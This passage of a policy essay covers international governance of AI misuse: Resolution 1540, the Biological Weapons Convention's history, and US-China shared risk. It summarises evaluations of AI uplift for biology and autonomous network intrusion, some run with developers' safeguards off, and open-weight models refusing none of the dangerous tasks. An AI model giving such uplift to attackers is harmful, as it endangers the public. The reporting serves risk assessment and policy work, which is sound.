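Almost every state has therefore given the committee some information, but many have done little since. Smith and colleagues blame this mostly on staff shortages and disorganised records, and less on political resistance. If they are right, practical help would achieve more than pressure. Forty-six states and 20 organisations offer help, but the committee received only five requests for it in the year the chair described.

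The reports are also weak evidence of what happens in practice, because a government can describe a law accurately without saying whether the police enforce it. Still, the resolution seems to have changed what states do. Brockmann links it, and the assistance programmes that followed, to a significant increase in the number of countries with export controls. These countries had to write laws and set up licensing offices, which is more than most declarations on AI have required.

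The resolution already covers some AI misuse. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to help make a pathogen is trying to obtain a biological weapon, and every state must have a law against that. But a state can pass such a law and still let its companies release models without safeguards. The resolution's definition of related materials includes technology on national control lists, so a government could bring a dangerous biological design tool under it by listing the tool, though no government is required to do so.

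Rivalry has damaged the committee more than it has damaged the rule. In November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council unanimously extended the committee's mandate for ten years. But the committee has struggled with its daily work. According to the United Nations, it was still trying in August 2025 to approve its programme for a period ending in January 2026. By March 2026 it had no chair for the year and only six of its nine experts. Security Council Report says the United States wants to give the experts more freedom, while Russia wants to keep them under strict control. The experts have missed regional meetings because one member of the committee objected.

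### Who has to agree

Amodei's coalition would leave out the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight language models. Denying them chips might delay their next models but would not affect models people have already downloaded. Careful members would therefore remain exposed to safety arbitrage, although their rules would still reduce routine cybercrime.

Amodei expects outsiders to join over time because of the benefits, but the Australia Group's history is not encouraging. It has admitted only two states since 2007, Mexico and India, and China has become a leading critic. An AI coalition would also have the problem of asking China to accept its safety standards while trying to deny it chips.

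Rules for every state avoid this gap but are harder to agree on. If each state independently has a 98 per cent chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all 42 states in the Australia Group accept it is 0.98⁴², or about 43 per cent. For all 189 members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which also decides by consensus, the chance is about 2 per cent. Real governments influence each other, and like-minded ones tend to agree, so a group like the Australia Group probably has a better chance than 43 per cent.

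Diplomats can improve the odds of a broad agreement by asking for less. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration in New Delhi calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. The declaration contained no concrete commitments to regulate the technology, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026).

Resolution 1540 avoided the problem because the Security Council has only 15 members. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. In this example, the probability that all five would accept the draft is about 90 per cent. The drawback is that most states have no vote. Some complained in 2004 that the Council was making law for the whole world, and they would probably complain again if it made rules for AI the same way.

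The Australia Group and Resolution 1540 have also complemented each other. The resolution required states to control exports but did not give them a detailed list of what to control, and many adopted the group's lists. AI rules could develop in the same way. A few countries with strong AI industries would create and publish tests and safeguards. The Security Council would then require every state to have laws against AI misuse, and governments without much expertise could copy the published methods.

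China would have to be one of those few countries, because its companies make so many of the models the rules would need to cover. It might also refuse to support a resolution that made a rival club's standards the norm. The United States has a veto too and, given what Kratsios told the Council in September 2026, would probably use it against anything resembling global regulation. A resolution that left each country to write its own rules, as Resolution 1540 does, would be closer to what he said he wanted.

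## How far the danger from misuse is shared

The case for cooperating without verification assumes that AI misuse endangers both countries and that both governments believe it does. The evidence of a common danger is strongest for cyber attacks, where the two countries' interests also conflict most. Their interests are closer on biological threats, but nobody has good measurements of how much the newest models would help a biological attacker.

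### What AI added for beginners in a laboratory

The best public evidence on biology comes from a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt, without a teacher, five tasks that served as a safe stand-in for the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the developers' filters against dangerous requests turned off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

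The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help most with one routine task, which 69 per cent of the AI group and 55 per cent of the others completed, but even that difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

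With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

The researchers therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have reduced people's chances or more than doubled them, but the estimated probability that it helped was about 85 per cent. The AI group also got further before failing, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

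These estimates are weak evidence of what late-2026 models add. Most of the models in the trial are now more than a year old, and current ones can carry out much longer tasks and operate specialised software. The participants were also poor at getting help from AI. Four in ten of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. A trained biologist would be better at spotting a wrong answer, and might gain more or less from AI than a beginner. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as a worst case.

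The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials or join the separate tasks into one project.

Anthropic has judged its newer models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower covers help with known kinds of weapons, and the higher covers help with novel ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a stronger model, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

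Anthropic's judgements are compatible with the trial's results. A developer has to decide on safeguards before anyone can show that a model has helped an attacker, so it makes sense to act on a danger that a trial has not ruled out. But the company is judging its own product, and the Chinese government has no particular reason to accept its word.

Even a modest increase in attackers' chances of success from AI could matter to both countries. Suppose 50 groups attempt a biological attack over a decade, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 5 per cent. If AI multiplies each group's chance by 1.4, that rises to about 7 per cent, and if it multiplies it by 2.6, to about 12 per cent. The starting numbers are invented and leave out people who would try only because AI was available, and neither government knows which factor applies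 to current models. Still, both countries would face much of any increase, because outbreaks cross borders.

### A hardened network and a weekend's work

The evidence on cyber attacks is newer and more direct. On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of a test on its hardest simulated company network, which it calls Zero Energy. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier networks, but it built this one without a planted route and followed many standard defensive practices. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed.

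GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded. Successful GPT-6.2 Astra runs had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models also formed hypotheses about how to get in and built their own tools to test them, which AISI had not seen before in its networks.

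Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it, so the test could not show whether a model would go undetected. A setup error also gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, so they started roughly where an attacker who already had a foothold would. But they had no internet access, and AISI regards the result as a minimum for what they can do.

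AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the top level on its scale for cyber danger. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. AISI's test is mainly relevant to the second criterion.

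Test results are more mixed for attacks on real systems. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the newer model still failed most of the challenges.

None of this depends on the victim's country. A Chinese manufacturer with an ordinary company network would probably be no safer from these models than a British one. A small criminal group could afford a typical run.

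### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 many organisations had to prepare for an attack on PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others limited access to their sites for a time because they feared that attackers using AI would move faster than the fixes, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

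By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation. Three days later, *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (Zorz, 2026) reported that attackers had combined the PHP flaws with another bug to take over firewalls. There were so many serious disclosures that month that people began to call it "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described the label as marking the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise.

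The emergency is better evidence of how AI helps defenders than of how it helps attackers, because AI's clearest role was finding the flaws so that somebody could fix them. It also shows why the two countries' exposure overlaps, since American and Chinese organisations run much of the same software. A flaw that nobody reports leaves users in both countries exposed, and a fix protects those who install it.

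### How open weights spread the exposure

For a while, a developer can limit who uses its most dangerous model. This protection weakens when another company publishes the weights of a model that is nearly as capable, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

How long this takes depends on what one measures. Epoch AI, a research group, combines cybersecurity tests into a single index. In October 2026 the highest-scoring open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 160. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) placed it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March, at 157, and GPT-5.5 from April, at 162. Open-weight models were therefore six to seven months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives the same figure. The leading closed models had by then reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

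Other estimates are similar or shorter.

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for models of January to September 2025 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

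The two AISI figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The open-weight models came closer to the frontier on short tasks than on long attacks, where they tended to stall partway. AISI considers the comparison on long attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer networks to test on. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the shorter lag in general ability, 93 days, for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. General ability is a poor guide to hacking skill, so the cyber estimates matter more here.

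OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, a model that anyone can download will match it between about March and June 2027. This is only a projection, and AISI warns that its July result does not show whether open-weight developers can repeat the large jumps that closed models made in spring 2026. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber when it came out, but well behind the strongest closed American models.

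Some attackers do not need the strongest model. When developers publish a fix for a program, the fix also reveals the flaw, and users are exposed until they receive the update. Lee found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had them, for about $1,000 each. Because the model is open-weight, an attacker in any country could do the same, and no company could stop them by closing an account.

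The same may be starting to happen with biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models on biological as well as cyber tasks, and refused none of the dangerous ones. But as the trial showed, a model that does well on such tasks may not help a beginner succeed in a laboratory.

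The lag gives defenders time to prepare, but only if they can use the closed models. Under Washington's limits on Mythos 5, an American bank might have been able to search its systems with that model, while a Chinese bank would have had to wait for a comparable Chinese one. The two countries will therefore face many of the same attackers with unequal time to prepare, which gives Beijing less reason to see American access rules as a shared safety measure.

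### How China describes the danger

Chinese officials' written concerns about AI misuse are quite close to those of American officials. In September 2025, a national standards committee on cybersecurity and China's computer emergency response centre published version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. It warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to gain knowledge and abilities related to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that this could defeat existing controls. It also recognises that open models can make it easier for criminals to build malicious ones.

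The framework is guidance and does not bind companies. It also covers many other risks, from biased answers to harm to social order, so we can't infer from its passage on weapons how highly Chinese leaders rank the danger. Still, Beijing would now find it hard to argue that misuse of this kind is a purely American concern.

Chinese researchers have also tested AI models for this danger. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which describes its tests of 18 American, Chinese and other models. It used two limits, a yellow line that serves as an early warning and a red line for risks it considers intolerable. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber attacks. However, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological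 and chemical risks.

The paper's finding on biology is closer to Anthropic's caution than to reassurance. Anthropic added that it would need to study in more detail how an attack might happen before claiming more. The paper's finding on cyber attacks is probably out of date, because it tested models from well before the jumps in capability in 2026.

British and American agencies have become more alarmed since then. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. Uren (2026), in Lawfare, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought powerful hacking abilities could be limited to well-meaning people. Chinese specialists had been similarly alarmed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos.

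Specialists in both countries recognise both dangers, which also appear in some official documents. But a government can believe that misuse is dangerous and still think losing the AI race is worse, so neither leadership necessarily puts these dangers first. Bessent has ranked the risk of China getting ahead above worries about safety, and the Chinese foreign ministry has warned against "fear-mongering" about AI.

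### Where the two countries' interests part

Cyber attacks are the harder case because both governments carry them out. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign in which AI did almost all the work, and attributed it to a Chinese state-backed group that had used Anthropic's own model, Claude. A safeguard on an American model that stops criminals can therefore also hinder Chinese intelligence. Beijing would like such safeguards to hold against anyone who might attack China, but not against its own agencies, and it cannot get an exemption from an American company.

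Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) adds a reported case from August 2026, in which suspected Chinese actors used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. The report does not establish who was responsible, and Booz Allen is an American defence contractor that stands to gain from more spending on cyber operations. The report also recommends that the United States build and keep "cyber overmatch", meaning clear superiority, and speed up AI for attack as well as defence. If policymakers in Washington accept this advice, they will value some of the same abilities that a misuse agreement is meant to limit.

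States also have conflicting incentives when it comes to fixing software. A spy can use an unknown flaw only until somebody repairs it. An American or Chinese agency that finds one with AI can report it to protect its own country's companies, or keep it secret to use against the other country and risk someone else, including criminals, finding it too. That risk grows as AI finds flaws faster. This might push both governments to report more flaws, although they could also use their secret ones sooner.

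Criminals can also choose whom to attack. If they mostly attack foreigners, their own government suffers less and has less reason to restrain the models they use. Open weights make it riskier for a government such as China's to tolerate this, because criminals everywhere can use the same model, including those who attack China.

The common interest in cyber security is therefore narrower than talk of a shared threat suggests. Both countries have an interest in preventing attacks on things they both depend on, such as widely used software and banks, and in preventing accidents that one side might mistake for an attack by the other. This common interest does not extend to stopping espionage, which neither government seems willing to give up.

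Neither the American nor the Chinese government gains much from a successful biological attack by terrorists, even one directed at its rival. Their conflict is over the states' own research, and officials from the two countries have publicly cast suspicion on each other's laboratories. If the two governments drew up a list of requests that every model should refuse, each might worry that the list would slow its own scientists while the other's military laboratories went on using unrestricted models.

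A list aimed at beginners would raise fewer of these worries, because a laboratory that already employs virologists loses little if a public chatbot refuses to coach an amateur through dangerous work. The conflict is sharper with specialised design tools, which are most useful to the scientists whose work a rival is likely to suspect.

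## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspections

The United States and China already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans an entire class of weapons but gives neither country the right to inspect the other. The convention has 189 members and no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Most other members seem to have complied, though nobody can be sure.

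### Nixon's decision and the text of 1972

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return. His advisers thought the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also worried that poorer states could afford to copy an American biological arsenal. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said privately that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. He could therefore give up biological weapons without knowing whether Moscow would do the same.

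Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone because talks on banning them together with chemical weapons had stalled, partly over inspections. Its draft would have let the UN secretary-general investigate reports that a state had used such weapons. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors, and American officials doubted that inspectors could find a hidden biological programme. The Americans settled for a treaty without verification because they thought a country that cheated would gain little. The negotiators dropped the British provision on investigations and let members complain to the UN Security Council instead. The convention took effect in 1975.

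| Article | What members must or may do |
|---|---|
| I | Never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins that have no peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them |
| II | Destroy existing stocks, or turn them to peaceful use, within nine months |
| III | Not transfer such items to anyone, or help any state to make them |
| IV | Prohibit and prevent these activities on their own territory |
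| V | Consult one another to solve problems |
| VI | Complain to the Security Council about a suspected breach, and cooperate with any investigation it starts |
| VII | Help a member that the Security Council finds a breach has endangered |
| X | Exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes |

Article I covers any agent whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (prophylactic means disease-preventing). A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Because the article doesn't list forbidden germs, it also covers organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972, including any designed with AI. But whether there is a breach depends on what the owner intends to do with the agent, which is much harder to establish than what the owner has.

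The complaint procedure has a more obvious weakness, since any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. Only Russia has used the procedure. In October 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories, after a formal consultation under Article V had settled nothing. Russia and China voted for an investigation, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

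### The programme that grew under the treaty

Around the time it signed the convention, the Soviet leadership decided to expand its biological weapons programme. From the mid-1970s much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Some Soviet officials apparently thought Nixon's renunciation was a trick. If so, the lack of verification did harm by leaving the Soviets unable to confirm that the Americans were complying, as well as by hiding Soviet cheating from the Americans.

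In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. Émigrés' accounts reached the West within months, and in March 1980 the US government, which suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, asked Moscow to explain. Moscow again blamed meat. People do catch anthrax from infected meat, so outsiders could not rule this out, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

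Meselson later helped to disprove the bad meat explanation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city to interview victims' families and map where the victims had spent their days. In the journal Science in 1994, the team reported that most had been in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory. Animals had died in villages further along the same line, and the wind had blown that way on 2 April 1979. This pattern fit airborne spores rather than bad meat. The evidence is strong, but it came fifteen years after the outbreak and only after a new government let foreigners in.

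American satellites had photographed suspicious sites since the 1970s, but a photograph of a building cannot show whether the tanks inside hold vaccine or anthrax. The best evidence about the programme as a whole came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a far larger effort than Western agencies had imagined. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet government in private. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites and saw test chambers and other equipment that made little sense for civilian research, but their hosts denied everything.

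Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, was more candid. In April 1992 he banned offensive biological work, and in May he told a newspaper that military activity had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. That year Russia also formally declared that the offensive programme had continued until March 1992, seventeen years after the convention took effect.

In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to let each other's experts visit non-military biological sites at any time, with visits to military laboratories to follow. The experts made several rounds of visits to civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, including Russian visits to plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer. The Russians then accused the Americans of keeping a weapons capability of their own, and the three governments could not agree on terms for visiting the military sites, where each had the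 most to hide, for both good and bad reasons. The visits had stopped by 1996. Western inspectors have never seen inside Russia's main military biological laboratories.

A government that relies on its own intelligence may miss an enormous weapons programme and still raise false alarms. The United States probably raised one in 1981, when it accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins in South-East Asia, partly because witnesses had described a "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists found that samples of the yellow material were mostly pollen in bee droppings. The United States never withdrew the accusation.

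### Why biology is hard to inspect

The Sverdlovsk laboratory and Biopreparat were large operations with many employees, yet they escaped clear detection for years. A smaller programme would be harder to find. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, points out that scientists can use the same equipment and processes to make a medicine or a weapon, so an observer cannot immediately tell which they are making. Some specialists have concluded that true verification may be impossible.

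Inspectors can learn less from the quantity of material in a biological weapons programme than in a chemical or nuclear one. A military chemical programme needs tonnes of material, and a nuclear one needs rare metals that inspectors can weigh. Bacteria multiply, so a state can keep a very small stock and grow more in a crisis. It can also clean its equipment quickly. Even if inspectors find traces of a dangerous organism, the laboratory may have had a good reason to work with it.

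Drug companies have their own reasons to keep inspectors out. A company may have spent years developing the strain of microbe that makes its product, and an inspector's sample could contain everything a competitor needs to grow the strain. AI developers have similar objections to inspection, because a copy of a model's weights could give a competitor everything it needs to reproduce the model.

American officials once tested how easily someone could hide a small biological weapons plant. In a project that the New York Times revealed in September 2001, a Pentagon agency built one in Nevada from commercially available equipment and used it to make a harmless substitute for a biological weapon. The agency wanted to know whether buying the equipment would attract attention, and apparently it did not. The United States considered the project defensive, but a Russian official who learned of it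 could reasonably have wondered whether it was.

The main evidence that inspections can work comes from Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave UN inspectors broad powers to search the country. They found that Iraq had imported far more nutrient medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. The next month, after a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein defected, it admitted that it had put some into weapons. Import records, site visits and a defector together exposed a programme that each alone might have missed. But this took four years in a defeated country under sanctions, and no great power will accept inspections on those terms.

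### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1991, after the revelations about the Soviet programme had begun, the convention's members asked a group of government experts whether verification was feasible. The experts examined 21 possible measures, from declarations to on-site inspection. They reported in 1993 that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could help. A paper of the BWC Special Conference (1994) recorded a "general view" at the conference that the report was a good basis for further work, but also noted unresolved questions about which agents to cover and in what quantities. The members then created an Ad Hoc Group, open to all of them, to negotiate a legally binding protocol.

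The BWC Ad Hoc Group soon disagreed over the open wording of Article I. Some delegates said inspectors could not do their work unless the protocol defined terms such as "biological agent". Others replied that any definition would in effect amend the convention. The group included both views in its draft without settling the disagreement. Both sides had a point, since a list gives inspectors something definite to look for, but a cheat could also use it to see what to avoid.

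By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had assembled a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other sites. An international organisation would have visited some of the declared sites at random, mainly to check that the declarations were accurate. Any member that suspected a breach could have asked for an investigation, which would have gone ahead only if enough of the organisation's governing council agreed.

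European governments supported the protocol although they knew it was imperfect. A state that cheated would have had to keep its weapons work away from declared sites or maintain a convincing cover story for visitors, and both would have made cheating riskier. Governments that suspected a violation could also have sought an investigation that no single state could veto.

The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the draft would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American drug companies had lobbied against random visits, and the country had more biodefence sites and biotechnology firms to expose than any other. The US government also feared that the protocol would weaken the export controls of the Australia Group, as several developing countries wanted.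 Other obstacles included two rival drafts still in circulation that year and objections from some other delegations to how the chairman had compiled his draft, according to a later account by CBW Events, a service that reports on the convention's meetings. In December the American under-secretary of state, John Bolton, proposed ending the group's mandate, and the talks have never resumed.

Mahley was probably right that visits to declared sites would rarely catch a small, careful programme. They would have worked better against a programme like Biopreparat. Its buildings were too large to hide, and visitors in 1991 did not believe its cover story. The United States therefore judged the protocol by the programmes that were hardest to detect, and gave it little credit for its likely value against a large programme of the kind that had actually existed.

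### The yearly returns

Without inspections, members rely on a voluntary exchange of information that they set up in 1986. Each government is supposed to send a return by 15 April every year. The forms cover high-security laboratories, biodefence research, unusual disease outbreaks, publication of research, relevant laws, past weapons programmes since 1946, and plants that make vaccines. Members expanded the forms in 1991 and simplified them in 2011, and have not changed them since.

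In 2023, 104 governments filed a return, a little over half of the members and up from roughly 70 in 2010. But only 31 of the returns for 2023 are public. The United Nations portal, *BWC Confidence Building Measures*, publishes a return only if the government that filed it consents, although all members can read the rest. Shearer, Potter and colleagues write in *BWC confidence-building measures* that many returns may be incomplete or inaccurate, and that few people analyse them.

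Nobody checks the returns, so their value depends on what a reader already knows. The Soviet Union filed them from 1987 without disclosing its weapons programme. Russia admitted the programme in a return in 1992, after Pasechnik and others had made denial harder. The US returns omitted the American plant in Nevada. A false return is still useful to an intelligence agency that has other evidence, because the agency can ask about the discrepancy, but it is of no use to a small country without satellites or spies.

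AI developers could easily copy this system by having governments report each year on their testing institutes, safety rules and serious incidents. Judging by the returns under the convention, perhaps half of governments would reply, and the missing and evasive answers would include the ones other governments most wanted.

### Four years of talks in Geneva

Verification returned to the agenda in December 2022, when the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its mandate, quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), covers verification and six other topics and allows for "possible legally-binding measures". It also requires consensus, so any one member can block the result. Many had wanted more. According to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*, delegates dropped many ambitious proposals from the text in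 the last day or so of the review conference.

The members hoped to finish by the end of 2025, but CBW Events (2025) reported that delegates had only reached page 21 of the chairman's 29-page draft when that year's December session ended. The annual meeting of members was supposed to follow, but Russia blocked its agenda, and delegates spent the only day they met on procedure. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported the Russian position.

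CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, either formally or in informal talks, by the end of the ninth session on 21 August 2026. But their agreement to each paragraph depends on agreement to the whole report, so none of it binds them if the report fails. On the first morning of the session, some delegates refused to confirm wording that their own colleagues had accepted in informal talks. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

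The remaining disputes do not follow the usual alliances. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections in the preceding sessions. But Guthrie (2026), who writes those reports, also recorded American doubts about the phrase "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. At one point Iran and the United States both asked for more time on the same proposal, and the chairman remarked that it was funny to see them agree. China has long supported a binding verification protocol for biology, while the United States has resisted one since 2001, so neither China nor the United States has a consistent record for or against inspections.

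The oldest dispute is over trade, particularly export controls, which developing countries also object to in the Australia Group. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes such controls as still deeply contested at the August session. Any deal on biological AI tools would probably renew this dispute, because countries that want a tool tend to see limits on access as denial of technology, even if the country that made it considers them prudent.

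Agreement would not bring inspections soon. The draft of October 2025 would create yet another working group, this time on compliance and verification alone. Its members would consider on-site visits, compulsory declarations and ways to investigate allegations, and would report by the review conference after next, which is due in 2032. The draft would also increase the convention's permanent support staff from four people to seven. (The organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons has several hundred.)

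The tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. In a video message, Guterres urged the delegates to reach consensus that week and warned that AI and other innovations were making the destructive uses of biology more accessible, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. If the delegates agree on a report, it goes to a review conference in 2027. Otherwise, many members may be unwilling to pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates are already wondering aloud about using a different forum.

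### Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised specialists, because American governments had avoided the subject of verification for most of the previous 24 years. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel.

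The White House published no plan. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a researcher who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, describes the December talks that followed. The United States submitted no paper, but on 15 December it held a lunchtime event at which Thomas DiNanno, the under-secretary of state for arms control, explained the proposal. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly returns, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, investigate outbreaks and screen orders for DNA. On verification, he said only that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", and he did not mention AI when he ended by calling for new thinking on verification. The speakers then avoided a question about how to ensure that an AI system used for verification was reliable.

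Some of the uses of AI that DiNanno suggests are sensible. A language model could read thousands of scientific papers, purchase records and job advertisements in many languages, and compare them with a government's return. This would help a support staff of four. But AI cannot obtain records that a state refuses to provide, and better analysis of the available records mostly produces suspicions that someone has to investigate.

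Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI system assesses 10,000 laboratories, ten of which are doing forbidden work. It correctly flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags one per cent of the rest, or about 100. Of the roughly 109 flagged laboratories, only nine, or about 8 per cent, are doing forbidden work. Someone would have to visit them to find out which, and the convention gives nobody that right.

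Trust is a further difficulty. China would not accept an accusation produced by an American company's model, nor would Washington accept one from a Chinese model. The members might agree on an open-weight model that each could run on the same public data, but a cheating state could also run it and adjust its cover story until the model found nothing wrong. Fluegel thinks diplomats should worry less about the details and use Trump's remark to seek American support for the convention in general. This was reasonable advice in December 2025, but the American questions about binding measures in August 2026 suggest that the opportunity was limited.

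### Did the ban fail?

It is easy to argue that the convention failed, because the states that most needed restraining ignored it. The Soviet Union, a founding member, ran a huge secret programme until it dissolved, and the convention gave other members no way to expose it. South Africa, also a member, had a covert programme in the 1980s. The US State Department has reported for several years that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which both deny.

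Others point to how few states have these weapons. CBW Events calls it an "underlying success" that the weapons never became widespread, and gives the convention a major part of the credit. In the 1990s American officials suspected around a dozen states of having or seeking them, and today they publicly accuse two of having active programmes. Some of the difference may come from poor intelligence in the 1990s. No government now openly claims to have biological weapons or a right to them. States that violated the convention hid their programmes, which slowed the work and made every employee a potential defector.

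The effect of the ban is hard to separate from that of the military drawbacks that led Nixon to give up biological weapons before the ban. If few generals wanted them, high compliance is weak evidence that the ban worked, as Downs and his colleagues would argue. But the Soviet Union wanted them enough to employ tens of thousands of people, so their lack of appeal can't fully explain compliance. The norm probably had the most effect on the many governments that were mildly interested. They could have afforded a programme but had no pressing need for one, and the ban gave internal opponents a good argument against starting.

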